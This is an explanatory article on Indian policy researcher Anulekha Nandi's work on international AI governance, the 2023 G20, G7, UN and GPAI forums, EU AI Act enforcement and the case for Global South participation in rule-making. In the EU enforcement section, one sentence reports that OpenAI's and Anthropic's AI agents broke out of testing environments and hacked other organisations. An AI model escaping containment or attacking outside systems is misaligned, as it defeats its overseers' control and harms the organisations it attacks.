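# Anulekha Nandi on global AI governance and the Global South

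## Anulekha Nandi and the international forums of 2023

Anulekha Nandi is an Indian technology policy researcher who writes about how countries build artificial intelligence (AI) and how they should oversee it. Most of her work concerns India. Some of it, largely written with colleagues, is about who makes the rules for AI internationally and how developing countries fare under rules that richer countries have made.

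Governments began to address that question seriously in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between May and December, the G20, the G7, the United Nations and a specialised forum called the Global Partnership on AI all worked on AI governance, though none of them made law. Two of their meetings took place in New Delhi. This work is the background to what Nandi and her co-authors published from 2024 on, although she seldom mentions it by name.

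### Career and publications

Nandi worked on digital rights and the use of technology in development before turning to AI. Her profile at the London School of Economics (LSE) lists research on children's safety online, time as a parliamentary researcher to Lord Toby Harris in the House of Lords, and a role representing India as a civil society consultant to the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation. That panel predates the UN's AI body of 2023 and had a separate mandate. She holds an LSE doctorate in management, on complex product innovation and algorithmic systems, according to *Dr. Anulekha Nandi*, a staff profile from the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER).

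Nandi wrote most of her AI policy work while she was a Fellow in the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a New Delhi think tank. She still held that post in September 2025, but a later profile, ORF Middle East's *Anulekha Nandi*, describes it in the past tense. ICRIER lists her as "Fellow (Consultant)", which is probably the newer job, though its profile is undated.

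Nandi wrote two of her pieces on AI governance alone. "The first international AI treaty: Progress with caveats", an ORF commentary of 22 May 2024, is about the AI convention of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation. *AI Governance in India* (Nandi 2025) is a four-page brief that the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, published in September 2025. The brief is the most reliable guide to her own views, and nearly all of it is about Indian policy.

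The rest is joint work. *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges* (Nandi and Yadav 2024) examined what drives India's AI industry and recommended that the country build its own infrastructure and platforms while finding partners for the capabilities it lacks. *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil 2024), published a month later, in June 2024, matters most for the international question. It proposed a way of regulating AI that combines international standards with each country's own aims. According to a footnote, the report grew out of a keynote that Samir Saran, ORF's president, gave at Stanford University that April. Its arguments are therefore at least as much his as Nandi's, and nothing in it shows which of the three wrote what.

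Nandi also wrote the introduction, with Andreas Kuehn, to a volume of essays from a US-India technology fellowship that ORF ran with its American sister organisation. The essays cover computing power, the future of work, and public-private and multilateral partnerships. On 12 February 2026 ORF published "Brave New World", which Nandi wrote with Anirban Sarma, Sauradeep Bag, Prateek Tripathi and Siddharth Yadav.

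Very little of this deals directly with the forums of 2023. *Moving Horizons* does not mention the G20, the G7 or the Global Partnership on AI. It criticises the United Nations because a General Assembly resolution on AI in early 2024 stopped short of proposing a discussion of changes to international law, but it leaves out the expert group that the UN set up in 2023. The 2025 brief quotes one phrase from the G20 and mentions the Global Partnership on AI once, in a list. Her treaty commentary is about an international agreement that a different organisation negotiated. The earliest of these pieces dates from May 2024, five months after the last of the 2023 meetings. ORF did publish a response at the time. In *AI Governance in India*, Sharma (2023) wrote up a round table of 23 November 2023 with three ORF researchers, and cited the G20 text, the new UN body and the coming New Delhi summit.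 Nandi was neither an author nor a listed participant.

### The term "Global South"

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The term is disputed, partly because it is a political grouping with no fixed membership list. The name is also geographically inaccurate, since all of India lies north of the equator, while Australia and New Zealand lie well south of it and are not included. A more serious complaint is that the label groups countries with large software industries and their own AI programmes with countries that have hardly any computing infrastructure, as if they wanted the same things from AI rules.

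China is the hardest country to classify because its government calls it a developing country, yet it is one of the two leading producers of AI. Saran and colleagues cite China, alongside the United States, as an example of the developed world's focus on innovation, and in the next sentence they cite Brazil, Argentina and India as examples of the Global South. Other writers would classify China differently, and any claim about how well the Global South is represented in a forum depends on that choice.

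Diplomats often avoid the term "Global South". The G7 leaders' statement on AI refers to "developing and emerging economies", and the ministers of the Global Partnership on AI preferred "low and middle-income countries", which can be checked against income figures. Nandi also avoids the term when she writes alone. Her 2025 brief calls India an "emerging economy" or a "developing country".

### Four forums, May to December 2023

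The G20 brought together 19 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, Russia and India. It admitted the African Union as a permanent member in September 2023 at its New Delhi summit, held under India's presidency. The leaders' declaration covers subjects from plastic pollution to sovereign debt and addresses AI in one paragraph, number 61. There the leaders listed matters that need attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight and privacy. They also reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles, promised to promote responsible AI for the UN's development goals, and said they would follow a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", under which governments would maximise the benefits of AI and take account of its risks.

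The slash in "regulatory/governance" allows both governments planning a statute and those that want only voluntary codes to sign up. The order of the clause also matters, since maximising benefits comes first and risks are only to be taken into account.

A G20 declaration is a political statement without the force of a treaty, but the AI paragraph is weak even compared with nearby paragraphs. Three paragraphs earlier, on crypto-assets, the leaders endorsed recommendations from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and asked for consistent implementation worldwide so that firms could not move to wherever the rules were weakest. In paragraph 48, they call for more "representation and voice of developing countries" in international economic and financial institutions. In the AI paragraph, they promise to share benefits equitably and hold "further discussions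 on international governance", but do not say who should take part in the decisions.

Outside researchers at the G20 Research Group later graded the members on that promise of cooperation and discussion. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave full marks to all 19 countries and the European Union. These scores seem more likely to reflect an undemanding commitment than a success, since the United States, China and Russia could all fulfil it completely within about a year.

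This is the only 2023 text that Nandi quotes. In the September 2025 brief she argues that India "must align with" the pro-innovation approach to keep its economy growing, and that the productivity gains should reach healthcare, agriculture, education and defence. The endorsement is a little awkward, because the brief opens by claiming that AI governance in emerging economies goes beyond "a simple optimization between promoting innovation and mitigating risk", which is very nearly what the G20 formula is. She may take the G20 phrase as a minimum that India has already agreed to. She does not discuss how the G20 arrived at the wording or whether it served other developing countries.

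The UN advisory body followed in October. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed individual experts rather than member states, drawing them from government, business, universities and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, so even a serving minister did not formally speak for a government. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and a director at Moscow's state institute of international relations. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the group had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and convened for twelve months.

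Guterres put the concern about inequality more bluntly than any of the governments did. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that expertise was concentrated in "a handful of companies and countries" and that this could turn digital divides "into chasms". He asked the group for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways to use AI to speed up progress on the UN's development goals. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023) adds the task of bridging existing governance initiatives and sets summer 2024 as the deadline for final recommendations. The group first met on 27 October and published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December. Its recommendations were non-binding and were meant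 to inform negotiations on a Global Digital Compact, in which member states would decide what to keep.

The Hiroshima AI Process went into far more detail and had the narrowest membership. It belongs to the G7 of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. The leaders started it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October, in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

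Under the code's eleven actions, developers should test a system before and after release, using both their own staff and outside testers. They should check whether it lowers the barriers to making biological or chemical weapons, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or can copy itself. They should publish reports on what each significant new system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. Under the ninth action, they should give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.

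The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes all of this as "voluntary guidance". The code has no penalties or inspectors, and each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way. The G7 did commit to developing monitoring tools in consultation with others. The first result, a reporting framework under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, took more than a year. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* dates its launch to 7 February 2025.

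G7 digital ministers completed the package on 1 December 2023, adding principles for everyone who deals with AI, including users, and a programme of joint projects. The Government of Japan, in *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), calls the package "the world's first international framework". This is generous, since 42 countries had adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, make the narrower and more defensible claim that it was the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

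The October statement mentions developing countries twice. The leaders hoped safe AI would benefit these countries and help close digital divides, and they told ministers to consult governments and others beyond the G7, "including developing and emerging economies". By then the leaders had already welcomed the code and called on companies to apply it. The G7 promised to review the text, and countries outside the group could comment on later versions, but they had no part in approving the first.

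Nandi's known writing on AI governance does not discuss Hiroshima specifically. The closest it comes is a general complaint in *Moving Horizons*, where Saran and colleagues call non-binding ethical principles "toothless" and argue that such principles bypass international law. The "toothless" criticism applies to the Hiroshima code, since ignoring it carries no consequence. Saran and colleagues also object that ethical principles are hard to turn into technical practice, but the code partly meets this objection by listing tests to run and reports to publish.

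Two days after the G7 statement, Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (1–2 November 2023). It was the first in a separate series of AI summits, which Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* traces through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi in 2026.

The year's last meeting was the summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in New Delhi on 12–14 December. GPAI is an intergovernmental forum on responsible AI that combines a council of ministers with a group of experts who carry out practical projects. It then had 29 members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, India, Brazil and Argentina. China and Russia were not members, and members had to accept the OECD's AI principles, which stress democratic values and human rights.

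GPAI's ministers approved their *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) on 13 December. It is the most useful of that year's official texts on national capacity. The declaration acknowledges "the need for equitable access to resources" if societies are to build competitive AI. It supports India's plan, as lead chair for 2024, to back projects that widen access to computing power, good datasets, algorithms, software and testing facilities. It also favours developing skills, infrastructure and risk management in low- and middle-income countries, makes sustainable agriculture a new priority, and commits GPAI to seeking more diverse members, particularly from those countries.

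These commitments are not legally binding, and the declaration sets no amounts or dates by which to judge the signatories. The ministers "support the intention of India" but commit no money to it. They agreed to adopt GPAI projects in line with each country's own priorities, and to develop domestic regulations and standards "as appropriate".

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister responsible, described the declaration in stronger terms than the ministers had used. According to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration*, he told reporters that the members had adopted it unanimously after a four-and-a-half-hour council meeting, and that it promised to put GPAI "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI". The ministers wrote that GPAI should be "a nodal initiative" with "a key role". They also noted the work of the G7, the G20 and the Bletchley summit, and asked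 GPAI to avoid duplicating the work of other forums. Within seven months GPAI had entered an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, which GPAI (2026) dates to July 2024.

Nandi treats these meetings as less important than the minister did. In the 2025 brief, she traces India's commitment to responsible and trustworthy AI to the government's own documents, beginning with the 2018 national strategy, and writes that India "reaffirmed" it at GPAI, the G20 and the 2025 Paris summit.

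## The argument for including the Global South in AI rule-making

The joint report *Moving Horizons* comes closest of Nandi's publications to a case for giving developing countries a share in AI rule-making. The case takes up only part of the conclusion and two paragraphs headed "Skin in the AI game", an idiom for having something at stake.

Saran and colleagues write that the United States and China lead in AI innovation and the European Union leads in regulation. Developing countries mostly supply data to the leading centres, where "much of the revenues and economic benefits accrue". EU rules also apply outside the EU, so developing countries must follow regulation that others wrote, which limits their ability to compete. Companies discuss regulation with policymakers in capitals such as Brussels and ignore those elsewhere. Many governments borrow principles from the EU and the OECD, although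 these "may not be contextually relevant for all societies". Saran and colleagues see an "AI regulatory divide" between the richer countries, whose institutions set the rules, and the developing countries that rely on them, and attribute it to the uneven development of AI.

They conclude that multilateral initiatives should "upstream sovereign imperatives for national AI competencies", which seems to mean that a country's own plans for skills, data, computing power and oversight should feed into international rules early. They do not ask for votes, quotas or reserved seats. A share in rule-making follows fairly naturally, since a government can hardly feed its plans into a text without helping to draft it, but they do not state this themselves.

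### Who builds AI and who regulates it

The claim about innovation is sound. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

The claim about regulation is too simple, because China also has binding AI rules. Seven months before *Moving Horizons* came out, the Carnegie India commentary *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (Sharma and Ramann, 2023) described China's approach as precise regulations for specific AI technologies. *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance* (Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman, 2023) treated China, the EU and the United States as an "AI Big Three" that shape both the technology and its governance to suit themselves.

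The EU has since moved a little closer to the other two by postponing some of the most demanding rules in its AI Act. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) says that "every major power chose innovation over accountability" in 2025. That is an exaggeration for the EU, which began enforcing the Act in August 2026.

None of this weakens the argument much, because a developing country has no more say when it faces three powerful rule-makers than when it faces one. But the number of rule-makers does affect what the country should ask for, since more say in Brussels would give it no influence over Chinese regulations or American policy.

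### Who supplies the data

The claim about data is the weakest part of the case. Saran and colleagues took it from *In an AI-driven digital economy, how can developing countries keep up?* (2023), an article by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD described many nations, particularly the least developed countries, as "often relegated to the role of mere data providers". Its evidence was that China, the United Kingdom and the United States hold nearly half of all AI publications and patents. That figure measures research output and does not show where the data comes from or who earns money from it. UNCTAD added that a handful of technology giants control most data flows and revenues, but it was describing digital services in general.

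For language models, the evidence suggests the opposite. Saran and colleagues themselves complain, a few pages later, about the predominance of English in training data. According to *Amplify Initiative* (2025), most large language models learn from text that is more than 90% English. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that 51.3% of the content in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, was on servers in the United States. India came second with 3.4%. Server location is an imperfect guide to where text comes from, since a Kenyan newspaper may rent space on an American server, and the developers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their exact mix of data. Still, a separate analysis by the Data Provenance Initiative, cited in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*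 (2025), found that the vast majority of the more than 1,800 datasets it examined came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia.

The least developed countries, where UNCTAD thinks the problem is worst, probably contribute the least. According to Okolo and Raji, only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access.

The claim may hold in a different form. Saran and colleagues write about "personal data", and people in developing countries generate plenty of that when they use foreign-owned social media and search engines. These countries also contribute underpaid labour and natural resources, which 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* describes the AI supply chain as relying on. But the complaints call for different remedies. People whose data a company has used without payment may want ownership rights or a share of the revenue,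 while speakers of a language that AI models handle badly may want companies to collect more of their data.

### How far EU law reaches

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An Indian firm that screens job applicants for a German employer therefore falls under the Act even if its software never leaves India, but a Kenyan hospital that uses a local company's AI on its own patients does not. The Act exempts military uses, many free and open-source systems, and research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

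The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

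The rules likely to matter most to exporters in developing countries, those for "high-risk" uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, do not apply yet. An amendment delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission now gives a start date of 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

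The most prominent early targets are American companies. The Commission has sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

Saran and colleagues are right that EU law reaches abroad, but it applies to anyone with a link to the European market and does not single out developing countries. Being subject to the law also does not entitle anyone to help write it. Exporters everywhere have to meet the standards of the places they sell to, and American companies have no vote on EU law either. The better argument is that other governments copy EU law, which scholars call the "Brussels effect", and then apply it to companies and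 citizens who have no connection with Europe.

A related complaint is that companies talk to Brussels and ignore other capitals. Evidence supports the first part. The AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers for a year before its enforcement powers began, and most of the relevant companies signed its code of practice. Saran and colleagues cite no evidence that companies ignore other capitals. That claim looks too strong for India, where, according to IndiaAI, a Microsoft researcher shared a panel with the IT ministry's top civil servant at the 2023 GPAI summit, though a panel discussion is not a negotiation. The claim may well be true of smaller countries. But companies pay attention to Brussels because the EU can fine them or exclude them from a rich market, and a place in an international drafting group would not give Bolivia or Malawi that power.

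### Whether borrowed rules fit

Okolo and Raji cite critics of the EU model who argue that poorer countries differ from Europe in their social norms, their economies and their ability to enforce a complicated law. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, for example, evidently reflects different concerns from the EU AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, while the strategy sorts risks by kind: environmental damage, faults such as bias and weak data protection, structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values. The environmental category includes electronic waste and the pressure that data centres put on water supplies.

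Rules that countries in the Global South draft themselves can also be poor. A 2023 Kenyan bill would require licences for AI and robotics, but critics say it is too narrow and lacks effective enforcement. A Nigerian bill calls for risk assessment but does not rank the risks.

The African strategy also shows that countries can depart from the EU model without taking part in forums run by others. The poor fit of foreign rules is mainly a reason for governments to have the freedom and expertise to write their own. It supports a share in international rule-making only where one rule will bind or pressure every country, as a technical standard might.

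If European rules can be wrong for Africa, rules negotiated by a Global South bloc could also be wrong for many of its members, because the bloc has no single interest. Vijayakumar, a consultant at the New Delhi institute RIS, reviewed the AI policies of nine countries, including Argentina, India, Mauritius and Qatar, and found that they shared ethical commitments but interpreted them differently. All nine already had AI policies, but UNCTAD reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have an AI strategy, so the review cannot show what the others want. Mishra (2025), in *Responsible AI & Global Governance*, describes differing approaches to AI within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and continuing tension between India and China.

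Disagreement among Global South countries is a good reason not to treat them as one party with one representative, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. The United States and the EU also disagree about AI regulation, and no one argues for excluding them on that basis.

### Counting the absent countries

The best-known figure on exclusion is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of the seven non-UN international initiatives examined in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Seven countries were party to all of them. The study is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Guterres appointed.

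Its sample consisted of the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, GPAI's 2022 ministerial declaration, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country counted as a party only if it had endorsed the text itself; membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. The countries absent from all of these initiatives included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European countries was absent, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European countries and their allies.

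The count of seven countries that joined every initiative in the sample means very little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join. The count of 118 countries that joined none does not have this problem. Every G7 country also joined other initiatives, so the count would still be 118 without the G7 statement.

The count of 118 absent countries depends heavily on what the advisory body left out. The sample excludes regional initiatives, a 2021 UNESCO recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly adopted one of those resolutions unanimously, so including it would have reduced the count to roughly zero. Other countries can also choose to support some of the sampled texts, such as the OECD principles, and a few of the absences may be due to choice or indifference. The count is good evidence that most developing countries had no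 part in the main initiatives led by rich countries, but it doesn't measure how much influence the signatories had.

Other writers have since overstated the finding that only seven UN members had joined all the major AI initiatives. Mishra claims that only seven "participate meaningfully" in major AI initiatives, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that only seven "have participated", omitting the word "all". But 75 countries had joined at least one initiative. India is not among the seven, yet it has chaired both the G20 and GPAI.

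The count for GPAI is less careful. In November 2023, Sharma and Ramann called India "one of merely four Global South nations among twenty-nine members", but did not name the four. On a broad definition, there were five by then: Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal. They may have left out Mexico because it belongs to the OECD. Either way, Global South countries made up less than a fifth of the members.

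Attendance at the AI summits has grown since 2023, when 28 states were represented, according to Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. In July 2026 the UN held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states.

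Saran and colleagues argue mostly from fairness and fit, which may not persuade governments that already help write the rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument is perhaps that AI rules have to be global to work, because bad actors can move to wherever the rules do not apply. The UN advisory body makes this argument too. The argument is useful, but it mainly shows that countries need to follow the rules. They could do so without having helped to write them, though they would have less reason to.

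### A seat, the agenda and the capacity to use them

Inclusion can mean a seat in a forum, influence over what the forum discusses, or the capacity to make use of either. These do not always go together, as Senegal's case shows. Senegal belonged to GPAI in 2023 and, as a UN member, had a place at the Geneva dialogue. It also has a national AI strategy and an active community of AI practitioners, GalsenAI, but hardly any AI industry.

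Senegal's seat has not given it much control over the agenda. The UN advisory body listed subjects that matter to particular regions but rarely came up in the major initiatives, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and help with building capacity. India, a much larger country, did change the emphasis when it hosted the February 2026 summit, moving the discussion from safety towards development and digital divides. But experts doubted whether the meeting and its declaration could alter the course of international AI governance, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). The number of forums is also an obstacle, because a ministry with one or two officials who understand AI cannot follow them all. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, blames overlapping agendas for reduced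 participation from the Global South.

Capacity is even further away. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes how Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language, was left out of Aya, a family of multilingual AI models. GalsenAI had worked to have Senegal's languages represented, but volunteers did not collect enough data in time, so the developers trained the models without Wolof. Such data is expensive because people have to write and label the examples by hand. Money for annotators might have helped with that, but a diplomatic seat would not have.

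This leads to the objection that giving Global South countries seats does not redistribute computing power or capital. Chatham House adds that the countries with the most of both have little interest in binding agreements. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Adding more delegations would not change either government's position.

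The objection is right about money and computing power. At most, a seat lets a country press for things like the global AI fund that the UN advisory body proposed, and richer members can still decline to pay for it. But Saran and colleagues also want countries to build national competencies, and much of their case is about unsuitable rules, which are easier to change than the distribution of data centres. A government with a few well-prepared officials can argue for a new risk category or a simpler reporting requirement without owning any advanced chips.

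## Shared international standards and national capacity

*Moving Horizons* focuses more on what AI rules should contain than on who should write them. Saran and colleagues begin by complaining that global AI governance consists mostly of non-binding ethical principles, which often cover a single sector or clash with technical reality. For example, a developer who tries to make a dataset represent everyone may have to collect more personal data, which weakens privacy.

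They illustrate the complaint with a Council of Europe treaty and a UN General Assembly resolution, both from 2024. The treaty is an odd example because it is binding.

### The treaty and the resolution

Saran and colleagues know that the treaty binds the countries that join it, but they object that it doesn't spell out obligations beyond following principles or explicitly address liability and responsibility for harm. This criticism is probably Nandi's, since the report cites her May 2024 commentary for both points. The Observer Research Foundation also lists a March 2024 piece by her on AI personhood and liability.

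Nandi is wrong about responsibility, because Article 9 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024), titled "Accountability and responsibility", requires each country to ensure both when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. She is right about liability, because the article doesn't settle who pays or what a victim has to prove. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a country's measures may include civil and criminal liability, so each government decides these questions for itself.

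The treaty sets out duties as well as principles, though the duties are loosely worded. Countries must give people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or heavily influenced, and a way to complain to an authority. They must also require tests "where appropriate" before a system is first used, consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights, and set up independent oversight.

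Saran and colleagues miss what seems to be a larger gap, the treaty's treatment of private companies. A country must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can choose "other appropriate measures", which the Council of Europe accepts may be voluntary. Countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects such exemptions to limit the treaty's effect.

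The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Countries outside Europe can also join, and Canada and Japan have signed. But the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* did not list India, Brazil or Argentina as signatories in mid-2026. *Moving Horizons* uses these three countries to represent the Global South.

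The complaint fits the General Assembly resolution better, because such resolutions are recommendations. Saran and colleagues wanted the resolution to open a discussion of international law because AI systems cross borders, are trained mainly on English and come from a narrow group of developers, and because countries differ greatly in their ability to build AI. Only the point about borders is obviously a matter for international law, and they do not say what change they want.

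### Responsive harmonisation and the four-part framework

They instead propose "responsive harmonisation", which means combining international standards with each country's own aims and revising both as AI changes. The international standards would supply common methods for testing, reporting and auditing. Each government would decide what it wants AI to do, which harms worry it most and who enforces the rules. They offer this as a response to the regulatory divide, since developing countries could rely less on rules designed for Europe.

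"Responsive" refers to the work of John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation. In his approach, regulators begin with support and persuasion and move to penalties when those fail. The framework has four parts.

**Governance capabilities.** When a new AI problem appears, officials should define it, work out whom it will affect, decide how far the rules should reach and choose which government department should handle it. Choosing the department can be hard because an AI service for farmers, for example, could belong to the agriculture ministry, the IT ministry or a consumer regulator, and each might assume that another was dealing with it.

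**Mapping of risks and responsibilities.** Officials then classify the risks by severity, cause and effect, and assign liability to the companies and others involved. The framework gives little detail on this step, although the authors explain well why it is difficult. A system that keeps learning can cause harm that its maker could not foresee, and it fits poorly with the legal idea of a defective product. Treating the system as an agent of whoever deploys it would make the deployer liable, which they say has limited the uptake of that approach. They do not choose between these options, so a government that followed the framework would know that it had to assign liability but not how. Article 9 of the treaty leaves governments in roughly the same position.

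Under the proposal, governments, businesses, users and academics would agree on guidance, reporting standards and benchmarks that help companies show they have reduced the risks, and would revise them as the technology changes. Such standards are binding only when a law or contract requires them. The international part of the proposal could therefore be as voluntary as the Hiroshima code, and national governments would have to make it binding.

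Under networked escalation, oversight can begin with self-regulation. If that fails, industry and professional bodies step in, then government regulators, and the last resort is to shut the system down. The starting point depends on how serious the risk is. The idea draws on an article by Braithwaite about developing economies, and it is attractive for a poor state because other organisations do much of the early work. Saran and colleagues expect companies to cooperate more readily if they believe the government can escalate.

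That belief may be hard to create. Nandi and Yadav write that India's IT ministry told large technology companies to seek permission before launching "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI platforms, then dropped the requirement and asked for labels instead. Dropping it may have been sensible, but a smaller country would have even less leverage over the same companies. Shutdown also has limits, because a government can order a service offline within its borders but cannot recall a model people have already downloaded.

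Two further proposals concern testing. The first, modelled on COVID-19 vaccines, would have developers try an AI system in a controlled environment (a "sandbox"), then test it at population scale, and only then sell it. Saran, Flavia Alves and Vera Songwe had already proposed these three stages in January 2024. The treaty already calls on countries to enable controlled test environments, but it does not include the later stages.

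The other proposal is regular audits of AI systems, similar to financial audits, with records that an outsider can trace. Auditing methods exist, but Saran and colleagues say they badly need standardising.

### An illustration: advice for cotton farmers

The following example is invented, because *Moving Horizons* does not work through a case. An Indian start-up licenses an American company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The start-up adds material on crops and pests and sells the result to the state of Maharashtra, which offers it to cotton farmers in Marathi.

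An international standard would cover what the American company has to do for any customer. The company might have to report which languages the model was trained on, how often it produces made-up answers and which tests it has passed. It might also have to warn customers before changing the model. These requirements don't depend on whether the customer is in India or Kenya, so it makes sense to set them once.

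A national test would check whether the advice is good in Maharashtra. Testers would ask the app about local pests, the monsoon and pesticides that are legal in India, in the Marathi that farmers use. They would also check that it refers people to an agronomist when it can't answer a question. Under the vaccine model, agronomists would try the app first, then farmers in a few districts, and then the whole state.

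Suppose the app recommends ten times the correct dose of a pesticide and a farmer loses the crop. If the mistake was in the material the start-up added, the start-up should answer for it. If the American company knew that its model garbled numbers in Marathi and hid this, much of the blame shifts to that company. If the state skipped the district trial, it should answer for that, and an auditor should answer for certifying tests that nobody ran.

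Liability is difficult to settle when everybody followed the rules and the model still produced bad advice. The law then needs a default, such as making the state compensate the farmer and recover what it can from the companies. *Moving Horizons* doesn't propose one. Without one, the farmer might have to sue several organisations, one of them on another continent.

The start-up would be expected to correct the dose first. If it didn't, an industry body could investigate, and then a regulator could order changes or take the app offline. Taking it offline would also hurt farmers who had come to depend on it, because they would lose it in the middle of a growing season.

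### Auditors and India's fairness standard

In a 2025 brief, Nandi argues that India's proposed AI guidelines overlook the need for a profession of qualified auditors. She wants audit mechanisms, standards for auditing and risk management, and a definition of auditors' legal liability.

Auditor liability is a useful addition because the prospect of a lawsuit would discourage auditors from being lenient with companies that pay for their own audits. It would also give the cotton farmer someone to sue in India. But an auditor would normally be liable only for a careless audit, so the difficult case above would remain unsolved.

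Her example of a standard is the Fairness Assessment and Rating of AI Systems (TEC 57050:2023), from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body. She proposes building it into ordinary compliance and auditing, and harmonising it with international criteria such as ISO 42001. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible and what records it keeps, while the Indian standard rates the fairness of a system. The Indian test could therefore serve as one step in an ISO-style process. Her proposal is the clearest example in Nandi's own work of what responsive harmonisation might mean, though she doesn't use the term there.

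A fairness test might show that the app serves Marathi speakers worse than English speakers, but it would not have saved the cotton crop, because an app that gives everyone the same wrong dose could pass.

Nandi also wants compliance duties to vary with a company's size and capacity, which should help the start-up. Less convincingly, she calls for "tangible investments" in oversight but insists that governance should not add to public spending. If the state won't pay more, companies will have to, and some will pass the cost on to their customers, such as the state in the illustration.

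### What India has and lacks

A country needs people, data and institutions to do all of this. In *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, Nandi and Yadav assess India's position using figures mostly from 2022 to 2024, some of which will have changed.

India's main strength was its skilled workforce. AI skills were 3.23 times as common across its occupations as the global average, the highest figure for any country. Indian developers contributed 24% of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022, compared with 14% for Americans, although users gave the Indian projects the fewest "stars", which are similar to likes on social media. But the country was short of an estimated 213,000 AI professionals, and many of its engineers went abroad for doctorates.

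Money and computing power were scarcer. Indian AI start-ups raised $3.24 billion in 2022, compared with $47.36 billion in the United States and $13.41 billion in China. Indian software firms relied heavily on foreign foundation models, like the start-up in the illustration.

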